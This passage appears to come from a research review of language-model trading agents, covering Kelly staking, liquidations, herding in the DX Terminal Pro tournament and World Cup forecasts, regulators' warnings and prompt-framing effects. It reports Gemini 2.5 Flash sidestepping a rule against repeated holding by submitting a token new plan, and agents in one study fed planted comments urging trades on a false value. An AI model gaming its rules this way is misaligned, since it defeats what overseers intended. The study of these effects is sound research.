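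Under the Kelly criterion, the cut would have to be even larger if the expected return stayed the same. For small price moves, a trader's long-run growth with leverage f is roughly fμ − f²σ²/2, where μ is the expected return and σ is the volatility. Growth is highest when f = μ ÷ σ², so the best leverage is inversely proportional to the square of volatility and here falls by a factor of about 32. If the expected return is zero or negative, as it seems to have been for this fleet, the best leverage is zero.

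Leverage determines how close a position is to liquidation, but the account's risk also depends on the position's size. If hourly moves are independent, a typical one-day move would change the value of the median position by about $53 in the calmest group and $429 in the most volatile one. The agents took about eight times as much risk per position in the most volatile group as in the calmest, partly because their positions there were larger, when they should have been smaller.

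The agents' choice of what to trade doesn't seem to explain the worse results in volatile markets. Barton and colleagues recalculated every position with the same fixed exit rule and found that the entries were about equally good in all six groups. Among positions that were never liquidated, the median loss grew from 0.09% to 0.54%, about as fast as volatility. We would expect this if the agents made similar losing trades everywhere and didn't adjust for the size of the price moves.

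### Which positions ended in liquidation?

Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the losses on losing trades. Momentum agents buy what has recently risen or sell what has recently fallen. Those whose users had set trading frequency to 5, the highest level, held only about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of all the others.

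Momentum trading alone doesn't explain the liquidations. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 closed positions, when the 18% rate would have produced about 75. A few reckless accounts don't explain the pattern either, since the high-frequency group included 70 agents.

It is less clear that the frequency setting itself caused the liquidations. High leverage brings a position closer to liquidation in a way that frequent trading doesn't, and some of these positions must have had much more leverage than the median. In DXRG's simulator, a long position at five times leverage survives until the price has fallen by nearly 20%. In the calmest markets, a fall that large would be about 13 times a typical daily move, yet 0.7% of positions there still ended in liquidation. Users who chose the highest frequency may also have asked for more risk, in which case lowering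 the frequency alone wouldn't help much.

Making agents think about liquidation didn't help either. DXRG tried prompts that required the agent to calculate how far the price could move before it lost the position. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but chose the same sizes as agents that didn't state it. Their positions ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues think that agents planning aggressive trades were more likely to mention the distance, so the calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations.

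### Adding to a position

Adding to an existing bet is also a staking decision. It is sensible if new information has increased the agent's edge, but dangerous if the price has fallen and the agent treats the lower price as a bargain without checking why other traders are selling.

Zhang and colleagues found that the six models in Prediction Arena differed widely in their ability to bet more when they were correct. Some won more than 80% of the positions they had added to, and others won less than 40%. On average, the better models made money on these positions and the worse ones lost money. Zhang and colleagues rank this ability as the second most important factor in trading success, after the accuracy of a model's first bet on a market.

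That ranking is hard to test with six models. A model with better forecasts will win more of its bets, including those it adds to, even if it picks which ones to add to at random. It would show a separate skill only if it did better on its larger positions than on the rest. A high win rate could also come from adding to contracts that had already become expensive.

The largest wins and losses show how differently the models sized their bets. GPT-5.2's largest loss on a settled position was $124 and its largest win was $162. GLM-4.7 lost $368 on one position but never won more than $18. Grok 4.20 lost $928 on one position, almost half of its total loss for the contest.

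Grok lost 20% in the main contest, although it had seemed to stake very well in an earlier 23-day run with real money on Kalshi. In that run it gained 10.9%, with an average profit of $63.89 when it was right and an average loss of $3.23 when it was wrong. This pattern did not last, and it may have come from a few cheap contracts that paid off.

### The same forecasts under five staking rules

Comparisons between models mix the effects of forecasting and staking, because each model makes its own forecasts. Wang and colleagues avoided this by replaying 58 proposed Polymarket trades under five rules, so that only the choice of trades and the size of the stakes could change the result.

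| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every trade | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Every trade, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 on every edge above five percentage points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on every trade that passed the risk filter | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly on the filtered trades | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

Betting more on trades with larger estimated edges was disastrous when the agent traded everything. Those trades must have done especially badly, which fits the earlier evidence that an agent's biggest disagreements with the market are often mistakes.

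After filtering, by contrast, the last two rules made the same 42 trades, and the change in stakes alone improved the return from −4.7% to +15.9%. The filter may have removed the worst of the large mistakes, so that the remaining edges were a useful guide to how much to bet.

The formula itself may also explain the result. For a contract that costs q dollars and pays $1, the Kelly stake is (p − q) ÷ (1 − q). With an edge of ten percentage points, the stake is 67% of the bankroll for a contract at 85 cents but only 11% for one at 10 cents. Quarter Kelly therefore puts much more money on likely outcomes than a rule based only on the edge. If the agent's expensive contracts happened to do well, quarter Kelly would have made money even if the size of the edge had no predictive value. Replaying quarter Kelly on all 58 trades would help separate the filter's effect from the formula's.

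The profit was $131, and the 95% confidence interval for the return runs from 3.8% to 30.0%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the trades as independent, and bets on related events can win or lose together. The replay also valued some unresolved contracts at market prices. Wang and colleagues were testing their own system on a small number of its past decisions.

One trade from March 2026 shows why the agent needed limits on its stakes. The contract was on whether crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month. The market price implied a 34.6% chance of "No", while the agent estimated 82%. Full Kelly would have put 72.5% of the bankroll on this one contract, and quarter Kelly 18.1%.

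The agent rated its confidence as only medium, and its published reasoning doesn't include a current oil price. The agent relied on a note on the market's page that a conflict had pushed oil above $70, along with the settlement rules and the short time left. An agent that sees an edge of 47 points in a busy market should suspect that it has missed something, but the Kelly formula calculates the stake as if the 82% were correct. In the full system, separate software limits the size of each trade and the total money at risk, and stops new trades after a large fall in the account's value.

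### Knowledge, execution or the harness?

The agents could usually explain Kelly staking and write the formula correctly, but they were much worse at judging how far to trust the probabilities they put into it. Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers in KellyBench, but it did no better, even in three runs where it could also use the Claude Code harness. Its average loss fell to 0.7% in three runs where it could see the criteria that experts used to grade strategies, which suggests that specific instructions help more than general literature.

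Some of the largest losses came from simple execution errors. In 13 of the 25 KellyBench runs, the agent had trouble using the betting tools correctly, and in eight it declared the season over while matches remained. Newer models may avoid many of these mistakes if they are more reliable in long tasks, but better execution wouldn't help an agent that stakes too much on a bad forecast.

The harness can limit the damage in both cases. If KellyBench had capped each bet at 15% of the bankroll, as Prediction Arena does for each market, Kimi's accidental bet would have been about £17,000 instead of £114,000. On DXRG's platform, a user's risk setting largely determines leverage, so the volatility problem comes at least partly from the platform's design. Barton and colleagues recommend that the trading software automatically reduce leverage when prices become more volatile.

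One of the fixed exit rules tested, which closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position. About 60% of that improvement came from the 205 positions that ended in liquidation. A more elaborate check, in which a small language model reads each order after the agent writes it, was less impressive. When it flagged the riskiest 10% of orders, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a check that used ordinary numerical data. Nearly nine in ten of the orders it flagged did not end in liquidation.

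Hard limits on stakes reduce the profits of an agent that can reliably find good bets. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event with a 90% chance whose contract costs 60 cents. The full Kelly stake is 75% of the bankroll, and even quarter Kelly, at about 19%, is above their 15% cap. The same cap would reduce the losses of an agent whose 90% estimate was unfounded.

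## Do agents herd?

Agents do crowd into the same trades. In a real-money tournament in early 2026, 45% of the active agents bought the same token within an hour. It is unclear how much they were copying one another, because they all ran the same model on the same market data and might have picked that token independently. In laboratory markets, agents have followed the crowd less than people do.

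### Imitation, cascades and common causes

The simplest kind of herding is imitation, in which a trader buys because others are buying. One form of imitation, the information cascade, can be perfectly rational. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) developed the standard models of cascades.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing, and its price is fixed at $50. Traders act one at a time. Each sees what earlier traders did and gets a private tip, high ($100) or low (nothing), that is right 70% of the time. The first two get high tips and buy, and the third gets a low one. Two high tips and one low one leave a 70% chance that the asset is worth $100, so the third trader should buy too. Everyone after that should also buy, whatever their own tips, so their purchases add no new information. If the asset is worthless, there is a 9% chance (0.3 ×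 0.3) that the first two tips are both wrong and set off a cascade of bad purchases.

A price that adjusts can prevent this. If the first two purchases raise the price to $84.48, the value justified by two good tips, a third trader with a bad tip values the asset at $70 and sells. Rational cascades can therefore occur only when the price adjusts too slowly to the information in earlier trades.

Traders can also take the same position without influencing one another. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) uses the established term "spurious herding" for cases where many traders' private information happens to coincide. Language model agents are especially prone to something similar, since thousands of them can share a model, a prompt and a data feed.

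Trading records alone rarely show which kind of herding took place, because the purchases cluster in every case. A better test would replay each agent's prompt without the signs of other agents' trades, such as a jump in volume. If the agents still bought the same token, their purchases had a common cause. If most of the purchases disappeared, the agents had been reacting to one another. To detect a cascade, researchers would also have to give the agents different private information and check whether they ignored it.

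### One token, 1,544 buyers

Barton and colleagues report that in DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin tournament run by DXRG, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour on 1 March 2026. At the peak, the agents made 441 purchases in a minute. Each agent took a turn 12 to 15 times an hour, so together they took roughly 690 to 860 turns a minute. If the turns were evenly spread, more than half of those in the peak minute ended in a purchase. Over the whole tournament, only about 4% of turns led to any trade.

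Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 selling cascades, meaning at least ten accounts selling the same token within ten minutes. The largest had 438 sales of one token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them. But a popular token could easily have ten sales in ten minutes without any herding. The agents carried out about 300,000 actions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, which is about eight for each of the 12 tokens.

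The accounts' holdings also became more alike. The average overlap between two portfolios, measured as the number of tokens both accounts held divided by the number that either held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. But the platform periodically eliminated the weakest token, and having fewer tokens to choose from raises overlap even if accounts choose at random. Two accounts that each pick five tokens at random have an average overlap of 0.28 if there are 12 to choose from and 0.47 if there are eight. The reported figures include no comparison with random choice, so herding may explain little of the rise.

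The results for most buyers of FEET are unknown. Barton and colleagues call 908 accounts launch-day buyers, but give results only for the 82 that still held FEET. Of those 82, 89% were losing money on the position, and the average loss was 20.1%. The other 826 may have done better or worse, since an agent could have made a profit by selling while others were still rushing to buy, or lost more than 20% by selling in a later crash.

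### Did the agents copy one another?

The agents could not communicate with each other. An earlier paper on the tournament, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), explains that they all read the same market data, and that each purchase raised the volume and momentum that other agents saw on their next turn. Both mechanisms could therefore have been at work. A common cause could have produced the first purchases, and the rising volume and momentum could then have led other agents to buy. The paper does not isolate a single cause. Users may also have contributed by giving their agents similar instructions about a token that was already attracting attention.

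A shared misreading can lead a whole fleet of agents to trade the same way. In testing before the launch, a token's price crashed as the platform was about to eliminate it, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Holders were entitled to compensation, so keeping the token could have been better than selling. The prompt had put the crash ahead of the payout, and many agents treated the falling price as a reason to sell.

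Agents that run the same model may still trade differently. In replays from DXRG's later platform, Barton and colleagues gave models the same situation three times and required them to trade. Two versions of Qwen 3.7 changed the asset or the direction in about 90% to 95% of cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 35%. That platform offered about 100 contracts and the tournament only 12 tokens, so agents in the tournament had fewer ways to differ. Still, copies of a model that varies this much would probably have needed a strong common signal to buy FEET together. Copies of Claude Fable 5 might crowd into the same trade more easily, since its choices varied less.

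Users' settings and existing positions also kept the agents from all trading in the same direction. Overall, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. But a period counts even if it has only one sale among hundreds of purchases, so trading could still have been very lopsided.

### Four companies' models and the World Cup

Models from different companies can agree almost as closely. At the 2026 World Cup, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok all picked the same most likely result in 96 of 104 matches (92%). None of them had access to the others' forecasts, so the agreement did not come from copying.

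Obvious favourites explain most of the agreement among the four models. If each model independently picked the favourite 98% of the time, all four would agree in about 92% of matches (0.98⁴). Ding and colleagues found that the eight disagreements came in matches where the odds were close to even. In each, one model picked differently from the other three, and in six of them that model was Gemini.

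The models may also have agreed because they read the same odds. Claude mentioned the betting market in all its forecasts and GPT-5.5 in 92%. Gemini mentioned it in only 12% but still usually picked the same team as the others. Either the football news favored the same teams as the odds, or Gemini used odds that it didn't mention.

A better test of herding would be whether the models departed from the odds in the same way. If all four rated the same underdogs more highly than the bookmaker did, obvious favourites couldn't explain their agreement. The bets suggest that the models often acted differently, since Claude bet mostly against the favourites and Grok almost always backed them. When they were more confident, Grok staked more, with a correlation of 0.85, and Claude tended to stake slightly less.

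Trading contests show similar differences in style. In the first season of Alpha Arena, Gemini traded about six times as often as Claude with the same prompt and data, and the models in LiveTradeBench had distinct portfolio styles. This is good evidence that different models don't all make the same trades. But agents with different styles can still all hold bitcoin when it crashes, and trade counts and final returns wouldn't show whether they did.

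Researchers could check for herding by comparing agents' positions over time. The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, a standard tool for studying fund managers, takes the difference between the share of traders buying an asset and the share buying across all assets, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), none of the studies it covers has applied such a measure to live trading by agents. The measure would be a better guide to herding than DXRG's count of selling cascades, though neither could separate imitation from a common cause.

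### How many independent opinions?

Agreement matters because many agents that make the same mistakes provide little more information than one. Suppose the errors of n agents all have the same variance and an average correlation of r. Averaging their estimates then reduces the error by as much as averaging this number of independent estimates would:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 3,454 agents would be worth only about ten independent ones.

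The r in this formula is the correlation between errors. The 92% agreement at the World Cup can't be used for it, because forecasters can also agree by all being right, which doesn't make the group less accurate.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, come closer to measuring herding. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent trends, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the gap explained, then compared what was left across models. Averaging what was left over any number of such models would still leave about half of one model's variance. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between models, which makes any number of them equivalent to at most about two independent opinions.

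After the gap was removed, the remaining behaviour of two models was more correlated the more capable they were, and whether they came from the same company made no significant difference. A bank that buys models from several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects. But the comparison used only 21 pairs drawn from seven models, and weak models may have looked more independent only because their answers were more erratic. The remaining behaviour could also include a sensible response to an analyst's view, not just error.

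A good strategy can also stop working when too many players use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, study a game in which players choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose weaker players pick side A 60% of the time, and stronger ones notice this and pick B 80% of the time. While the stronger players are rare, B is usually the less crowded side. Once they make up a quarter of a large group, the two sides balance, because the share picking A is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50. With any more of them, B becomes the more crowded side and the stronger players usually lose.

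In a pilot with 11 players, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small advantage over agents running the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and six Pro agents did worse than the weaker model. Giving each agent a private random number to help it vary its choices did not restore the advantage, because the choices rarely followed the number. The results are noisy and come from one pair of models, but they show how a model that does well alone in a trading contest could do badly once many people use it.

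### Laboratory markets point the other way

In controlled experiments, agents have herded less than people. Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated an earlier experiment that used 32 finance professionals in London. Its rules resemble those in the example with private tips, and one version also has a fixed price. Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro in place of the professionals.

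In the two versions that the professionals had also played, the agents followed their own tips in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The agents ignored their tips and traded in one direction at most 9% of the time, compared with around 20% for people, and when they did, they traded against the crowd.

The agents acted independently partly because they failed to learn from others. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset using only their own tip and ignored the information in earlier trades. When the price was fixed, joining the crowd would have been the better choice in about a third of decisions, but the agents followed their own tips more than 99% of the time.

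Hansen and Lee then told the agents when herding would be profitable. In a version where the price adjusts slowly, the agents went from never herding to herding in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore make them herd more.

Agents also kept prices closer to an asset's real value in a classic experiment known for producing bubbles. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which 20 identical agents traded a share over 30 periods. The share paid an average of 0.7 units per period, cash earned 5% interest, and the organisers bought back each share for 14 units at the end. The share was therefore worth 14 units throughout (0.7 ÷ 0.05).

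With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price was typically within about 0.7 units of the share's value, and with GPT-4o within about 0.9. With GPT-3.5, the worst of six models, the price was off by about 5. The average price in 19 markets of human traders was off by about 21, an error larger than the share's value. These distances are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Henning and colleagues report.

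Some bubbles still formed. Grok-2 produced one followed by a crash, and prices in the GPT-3.5 market kept rising. Mixing models from several companies didn't reliably prevent bubbles either. When the researchers put four agents from each of the six models into the same market, prices stayed near 14 in two runs, but the third had a noticeable bubble with a lower peak than in the human markets.

An agent's instructions can affect its trading as much as the underlying model does. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which prompts assigned agents roles such as value investor, momentum trader and market maker. The agents stuck to their assigned strategies even when they lost money, and whether bubbles formed depended on the mix of roles. If many users asked for momentum trading, their agents could all buy as prices rose, even if the same model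 would have sold under a different prompt.

### Why live trading could be different

The low rate of herding in Hansen and Lee's experiment may not carry over to live markets, because each of their agents had a private tip. Agents in a live contest often see the same prices and news, so trusting their own information can lead them all to the same trade. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave out the risk that arises when many firms use similar models.

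Henning and colleagues' agents could also calculate what the share was worth, which nobody can do for a memecoin such as FEET. A shared valuation method stabilises a market only if its valuations are roughly right. These experiments also lacked leverage, which can force agents to sell when the price falls, regardless of what they think the asset is worth. All the models in both experiments are now old.

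Ross and colleagues found that agents can make prices more or less accurate, depending on whether the information they all see is correct. In their simulated market, replacing random traders with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 model brought prices closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so this was a severe test of obedience as well as judgement. But a false report that reached many real agents at once could distort prices in a similar way.

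But agents don't always coordinate when they face the same problem. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. The investors based on language models held differing beliefs and coordinated less well than those based on a simpler learning algorithm, so their collective behaviour was harder to predict.

### What have financial authorities said?

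Regulators have focused on the risk that many firms will rely on similar models. In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Two months later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that firms using more advanced AI trading strategies could take increasingly correlated positions and amplify shocks by acting alike under stress.

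The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised a similar concern in a 2026 consultation. It warned that shared models and data, and reliance on a few providers, could amplify herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The FSB has since finalised 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI.

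Warnings about herding are mostly about the future. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote to a parliamentary committee on 1 April 2026 that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). But she added that the risks could increase rapidly, and that the Bank was working with other countries to simulate when trading agents might herd. In June, she told a conference of central bankers that agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers", as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. She also doubted that firms could realistically keep a person involved in every action an agent takes.

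## How much do wording and presentation change decisions?

Wording and presentation can both change an agent's trades substantially, though few studies have measured the effect properly. The best evidence comes from DXRG's platform for perpetual futures, where agents chose contracts that barely made a displayed list 1.75 times as often as those that just missed it. Alpha Arena's comparison of four sets of instructions is much weaker evidence, because each model traded only one account with each set.

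### Instructions and framing

Some changes to a prompt should change an agent's trades. If a user tells it to preserve capital, for example, it should take less risk. Changing only how information is presented should make no difference. Ten prices contain the same information whether the newest comes first or last, as long as the prompt says which. An agent that trades differently when only their order changes is making a framing error.

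Many real changes to a prompt alter both the information and its presentation. A list of the day's three biggest gainers gives an agent information about the market, but the cutoff at three is arbitrary. The order of two sentences can also hint at what the user considers important. In one of DXRG's tests, agents sold a crashing token after reading a prompt that mentioned the crash before the compensation due to holders. If reversing the order would have changed their decision, they made a framing error.

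### Small changes before Alpha Arena

In trial runs before its first season, Nof1 found the models "highly sensitive to seemingly trivial prompt changes". For example, early prompts listed the newest figures first, and several models read them as if the oldest came first, even though notes in the prompt explained the order.

The prompt for Claude's bitcoin trade contained ten prices at three-minute intervals, rising from $107,726.50 to $107,982.50. An agent that read the figures backwards would have seen a fall of $256 instead of a rise, and a momentum indicator dropping from 117 to 11 instead of climbing from 11 to 117. It might then have bet against bitcoin when the data favoured buying it. Nof1 fixed the problem by putting the oldest figures first.

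The models had probably learned to expect the usual order, so this was more a reading error than a change of strategy. The error is easy to fix but hard to notice, because an agent that reads its data backwards looks like any other bad trader.

The early prompts also used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably. Some models guessed the meaning correctly, while others became indecisive until Nof1 defined the terms. The indecision is less clearly an error, because the two phrases could refer to different amounts. Nof1 argues that a reliable agent should make a clear assumption and proceed. That is reasonable for a small trade, but an agent may be right to hesitate before a large one when it is unclear how much money is available.

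Agents can also get confused by their own wording, because the harness shows them their earlier exit plans. A small Qwen model bought at $4,463.70 and planned to sell after a 0.5% rise, but it wrote the target price as $4,477.47 instead of $4,486.02. It later noticed the mismatch, hesitated, and held the position instead of taking the profit.

A model can follow a clear instruction without behaving as intended. In one test, Nof1 barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't hold a fourth time, submitted a new trading plan to break the sequence, and went back to holding.

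Nof1 doesn't report how often these problems occurred or how much they affected returns. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may read such prompts more reliably.

### Four modes, one run each

In Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena, held in November and December 2025, eight models each traded in four modes. The table shows ForkLog's descriptions of the modes and the returns that the news site Aigazine reported for Grok 4.20, the overall winner.

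| Mode | What was different | Grok 4.20's return |
|---|---|---|
| New Baseline | News, market data, memory and a chance to improve its own approach | +0.48% |
| Monk Mode | Emphasis on preserving capital and managing risk | +3.66% |
| Situational Awareness | Access to the other models' results and its own rank | +34.59% |
| Max Leverage | High leverage required on every trade | +1.93% |

None of these is a test of framing. Monk Mode changes the instructions, Situational Awareness adds information, and Max Leverage takes away a choice.

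*Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, by a school student named Lu, has the most detailed comparison of modes. It covers seven of the eight models in New Baseline and Monk Mode, with results up to about 12 December, nine days after the official end. The last two columns list the New Baseline figure first.

| Model | New Baseline | Monk Mode | Average leverage | Fees |
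|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 | 9.1 → 5.7 | $966 → $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 | 8.1 → 8.6 | $907 → $529 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$679 | 8.6 → 7.1 | $1,299 → $582 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 | 9.4 → 9.4 | $1,305 → $1,923 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 | 8.9 → 8.8 | $2,086 → $364 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | −$1,045 | 9.2 → 8.5 | $2,114 → $1,830 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 | 8.4 → 8.8 | $1,876 → $1,067 |

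All seven models did better in Monk Mode, and their average loss fell from 41% of the starting money to 7%. Lower fees account for only about a sixth of the improvement. Most used similar leverage in both modes, so the rest must have come from smaller positions, less time in the market or luckier trades.

If the mode made no difference and the accounts were independent, the chance of all seven doing better in Monk Mode would be one in 128. But the accounts weren't independent, because the models traded the same few technology stocks in the same weeks. One bad stretch could have hurt most of the New Baseline accounts at once. An instruction to be careful also looks good when trading loses money, and might have looked bad in a more profitable month.

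Grok's accounts show how unreliable a comparison of single runs can be. On 3 December, the official closing date, its New Baseline account was up 12.2% and its Monk Mode account was down 0.5%. By about 12 December, Monk Mode was ahead. Grok's Situational Awareness account stood at $14,673 (up 47%) at the close, according to another report by Aigazine, and later at $13,459 (up 35%). The hosts of the podcast Limitless put it at $16,656 (up 67%) and suggested that seeing the competition had helped.

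Lu's paper also has errors. It concludes that Monk Mode made Grok trade less often, but reports about 1,005 trades in Monk Mode and 200 in New Baseline over the same ten days. Exchanges often fill one order in many small pieces, so these counts may be a poor measure of how many decisions Grok made.

To isolate the effect of a prompt, Nof1 would have to run many accounts per model under each prompt at the same time. It would also need pairs of accounts with identical prompts to measure the gap that chance alone produces, which was thousands of dollars in DXRG's tests. With leverage of about nine, one different trade can quickly create a gap between two accounts.

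In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues gave all six models the same standard prompt, apart from differences between the two exchanges, so wording can't explain why one model beat another on Kalshi. But it may have affected all of them. The prompt said agents could make money by holding contracts until the event is decided or by trading on price movements before then. The agents closed more than half of their Kalshi positions early, and they might have done so less often if the prompt had mentioned only holding.

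### A list that stopped at three

DXRG's agents could trade about 100 perpetual futures, but their prompts displayed only nine as the market's "movers": the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the most trading. Barton and colleagues found that 46.5% of new positions were in displayed contracts. If the agents had picked at random from all available contracts, the figure would have been 8.9%.

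This gap alone doesn't show that the display mattered, because many users had asked for momentum strategies and their agents might have looked for the biggest movers anyway.

Barton and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, a method for cases where a sharp cutoff decides who gets some treatment. Here the cutoff lies between the third and fourth biggest gainers, where the list ends. The two have usually risen by similar amounts, and a small price change could have swapped them. If agents simply liked big gainers, their interest should fall gradually down the ranking. A sudden drop between third and fourth is evidence that the display itself caused the difference.

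Agents opened 290 positions in contracts ranked third and 160 in those ranked fourth. After allowing for the general trend across ranks, they opened 1.75 times as many positions just above the cutoff between third and fourth as just below it, with a margin of error from 1.49 to 2.06. Contracts on either side of the cutoff were otherwise statistically alike.

The method measures the effect only near the cutoff, not how much the display helped the top gainer. The true effect at the cutoff may be larger than the estimate, since a contract ranked fourth for gains could still have appeared on the list of most traded contracts.

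The agents were free to trade the fourth contract, and nothing about the market made it a worse choice. But an agent can hardly consider a contract it hasn't noticed, and a person who sees only three names would probably favour them too. Whoever designs the screen can therefore shift a large share of a fleet's trading without giving the agents any instructions.

### Settings against written strategy

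Users of DXRG's two platforms controlled their agents with written strategies and the same five sliders, each set from 1 to 5. On the futures platform, each one-point increase in the risk setting was associated with 0.425 more leverage. At that rate, an agent with leverage of 4 at the lowest setting would have 5.7 at the highest.

When users named a leverage in their written strategy, agents followed it closely. The rank correlation between requested and actual leverage was 0.84, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the agents in the same order. Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage across trades, while market volatility had almost no effect.

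The agents are mostly following their users' settings here rather than making a framing error. The estimate of 0.425 may overstate the slider's own effect, because users chose their own settings, and those who chose a high one may also have asked for more risk in writing.

An agent's behavior is harder to predict when the slider and the text conflict. In DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin tournament, agents mostly followed the slider. Those on the lowest activity setting traded in 1.51% of their turns, and in 3.95% if their written strategy firmly told them to trade, so the text raised their activity but the slider still limited it. On the futures platform, agents often followed the text instead, and traded far more than their frequency setting called for.

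The two platforms had different models, markets and prompt templates, and any of these could explain the reversal. Users may mistake a slider for a firm limit when the agent treats it as a suggestion. Deleting text doesn't always remove its influence. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

In the tournament, 41% of the 87 users who never chatted with their agents made a profit, compared with 16.2% of all accounts. Barton and colleagues also report that users who wrote concrete, numerical instructions were profitable 4.2 times "as often as the median". The basis of that comparison is unclear. If it were the 16.2% rate for all accounts, 68% of these users would have made a profit, but Barton and colleagues describe the 41% group as the most successful. Users in both groups chose how to use the platform,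 so they may have differed from other users in other ways, such as trading less in a market with a 2.3% fee.

### Why didn't stating the danger help?

DXRG required agents to state their distance from liquidation, but this didn't lead them to take smaller positions. The agents that complied had a larger share of their positions liquidated (5.8% versus 1.2%).

The calculation was unlikely to help if the user's settings determined the agent's leverage. An agent set to a leverage of 5 can correctly report that a fall of nearly 20% would end the trade and still open it at that leverage.

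The whole difference in liquidation rates could arise because agents planning aggressive trades were more likely to state the distance. For example, assume that cautious trades end in liquidation 1.2% of the time and aggressive ones 12.7%. If 40% of the trades with a statement were aggressive and all the trades without one were cautious, the liquidation rate would be 5.8% with a statement and 1.2% without, even if the statement had no effect. To measure its effect, DXRG would have to randomly choose which agents were required to state the distance, then compare all of those agents, whether or not they complied, with all the others.

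Other changes to the prompt did little better. Adding 770,000 tokens of background didn't measurably improve the agents' top picks. A prompt that urged restraint in general terms scored slightly better than the alternatives, but Barton and colleagues call this result provisional, having already withdrawn two claims about which groups of agents made money. They conclude that fixing a problem caused by the platform requires changing the platform rather than wording the prompt more strongly.

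### Price charts and return charts

The cleanest test of framing used forecasts rather than trades. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o a stock's past 12 months as either a line chart of prices or a bar chart of monthly returns, then asked it to forecast either the next month's price or the next month's return. They tested all four combinations on each of 500 cases.

Forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher with the return chart than with the price chart. This is a large difference for a single month, since the stocks' actual returns averaged 1.12%. Forecasts based on price charts were below the stocks' historical average and those based on return charts were above it, so the choice of chart could determine whether an agent considered a stock worth buying. Asking for a price forecast instead of a return forecast made little difference.

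People tend to react in the opposite way to models. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2019) found that human forecasters were less optimistic when shown return charts and more optimistic when asked for a return instead of a price. A chart designed to correct human optimism could therefore make a model more optimistic.

GPT-4o may simply have read one type of chart less accurately than the other. That would still be a serious fault in an agent that trades from charts, but giving the agent the numbers might fix the problem. Not every change of presentation mattered. When Chen and colleagues relabelled a table of returns as changes in cash flow, the model extrapolated from recent figures in much the same way.

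Changing the instructions had much less effect than the charts did. With the original prompt, GPT-4o's forecasts from numerical data were 0.61 points above the historical average. The researchers tried four other prompts, including one that told the model to avoid human biases and one that asked it to first imagine the whole range of outcomes. The forecasts were still 0.56 to 0.87 points too high.

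### Three ways to ask for stock picks

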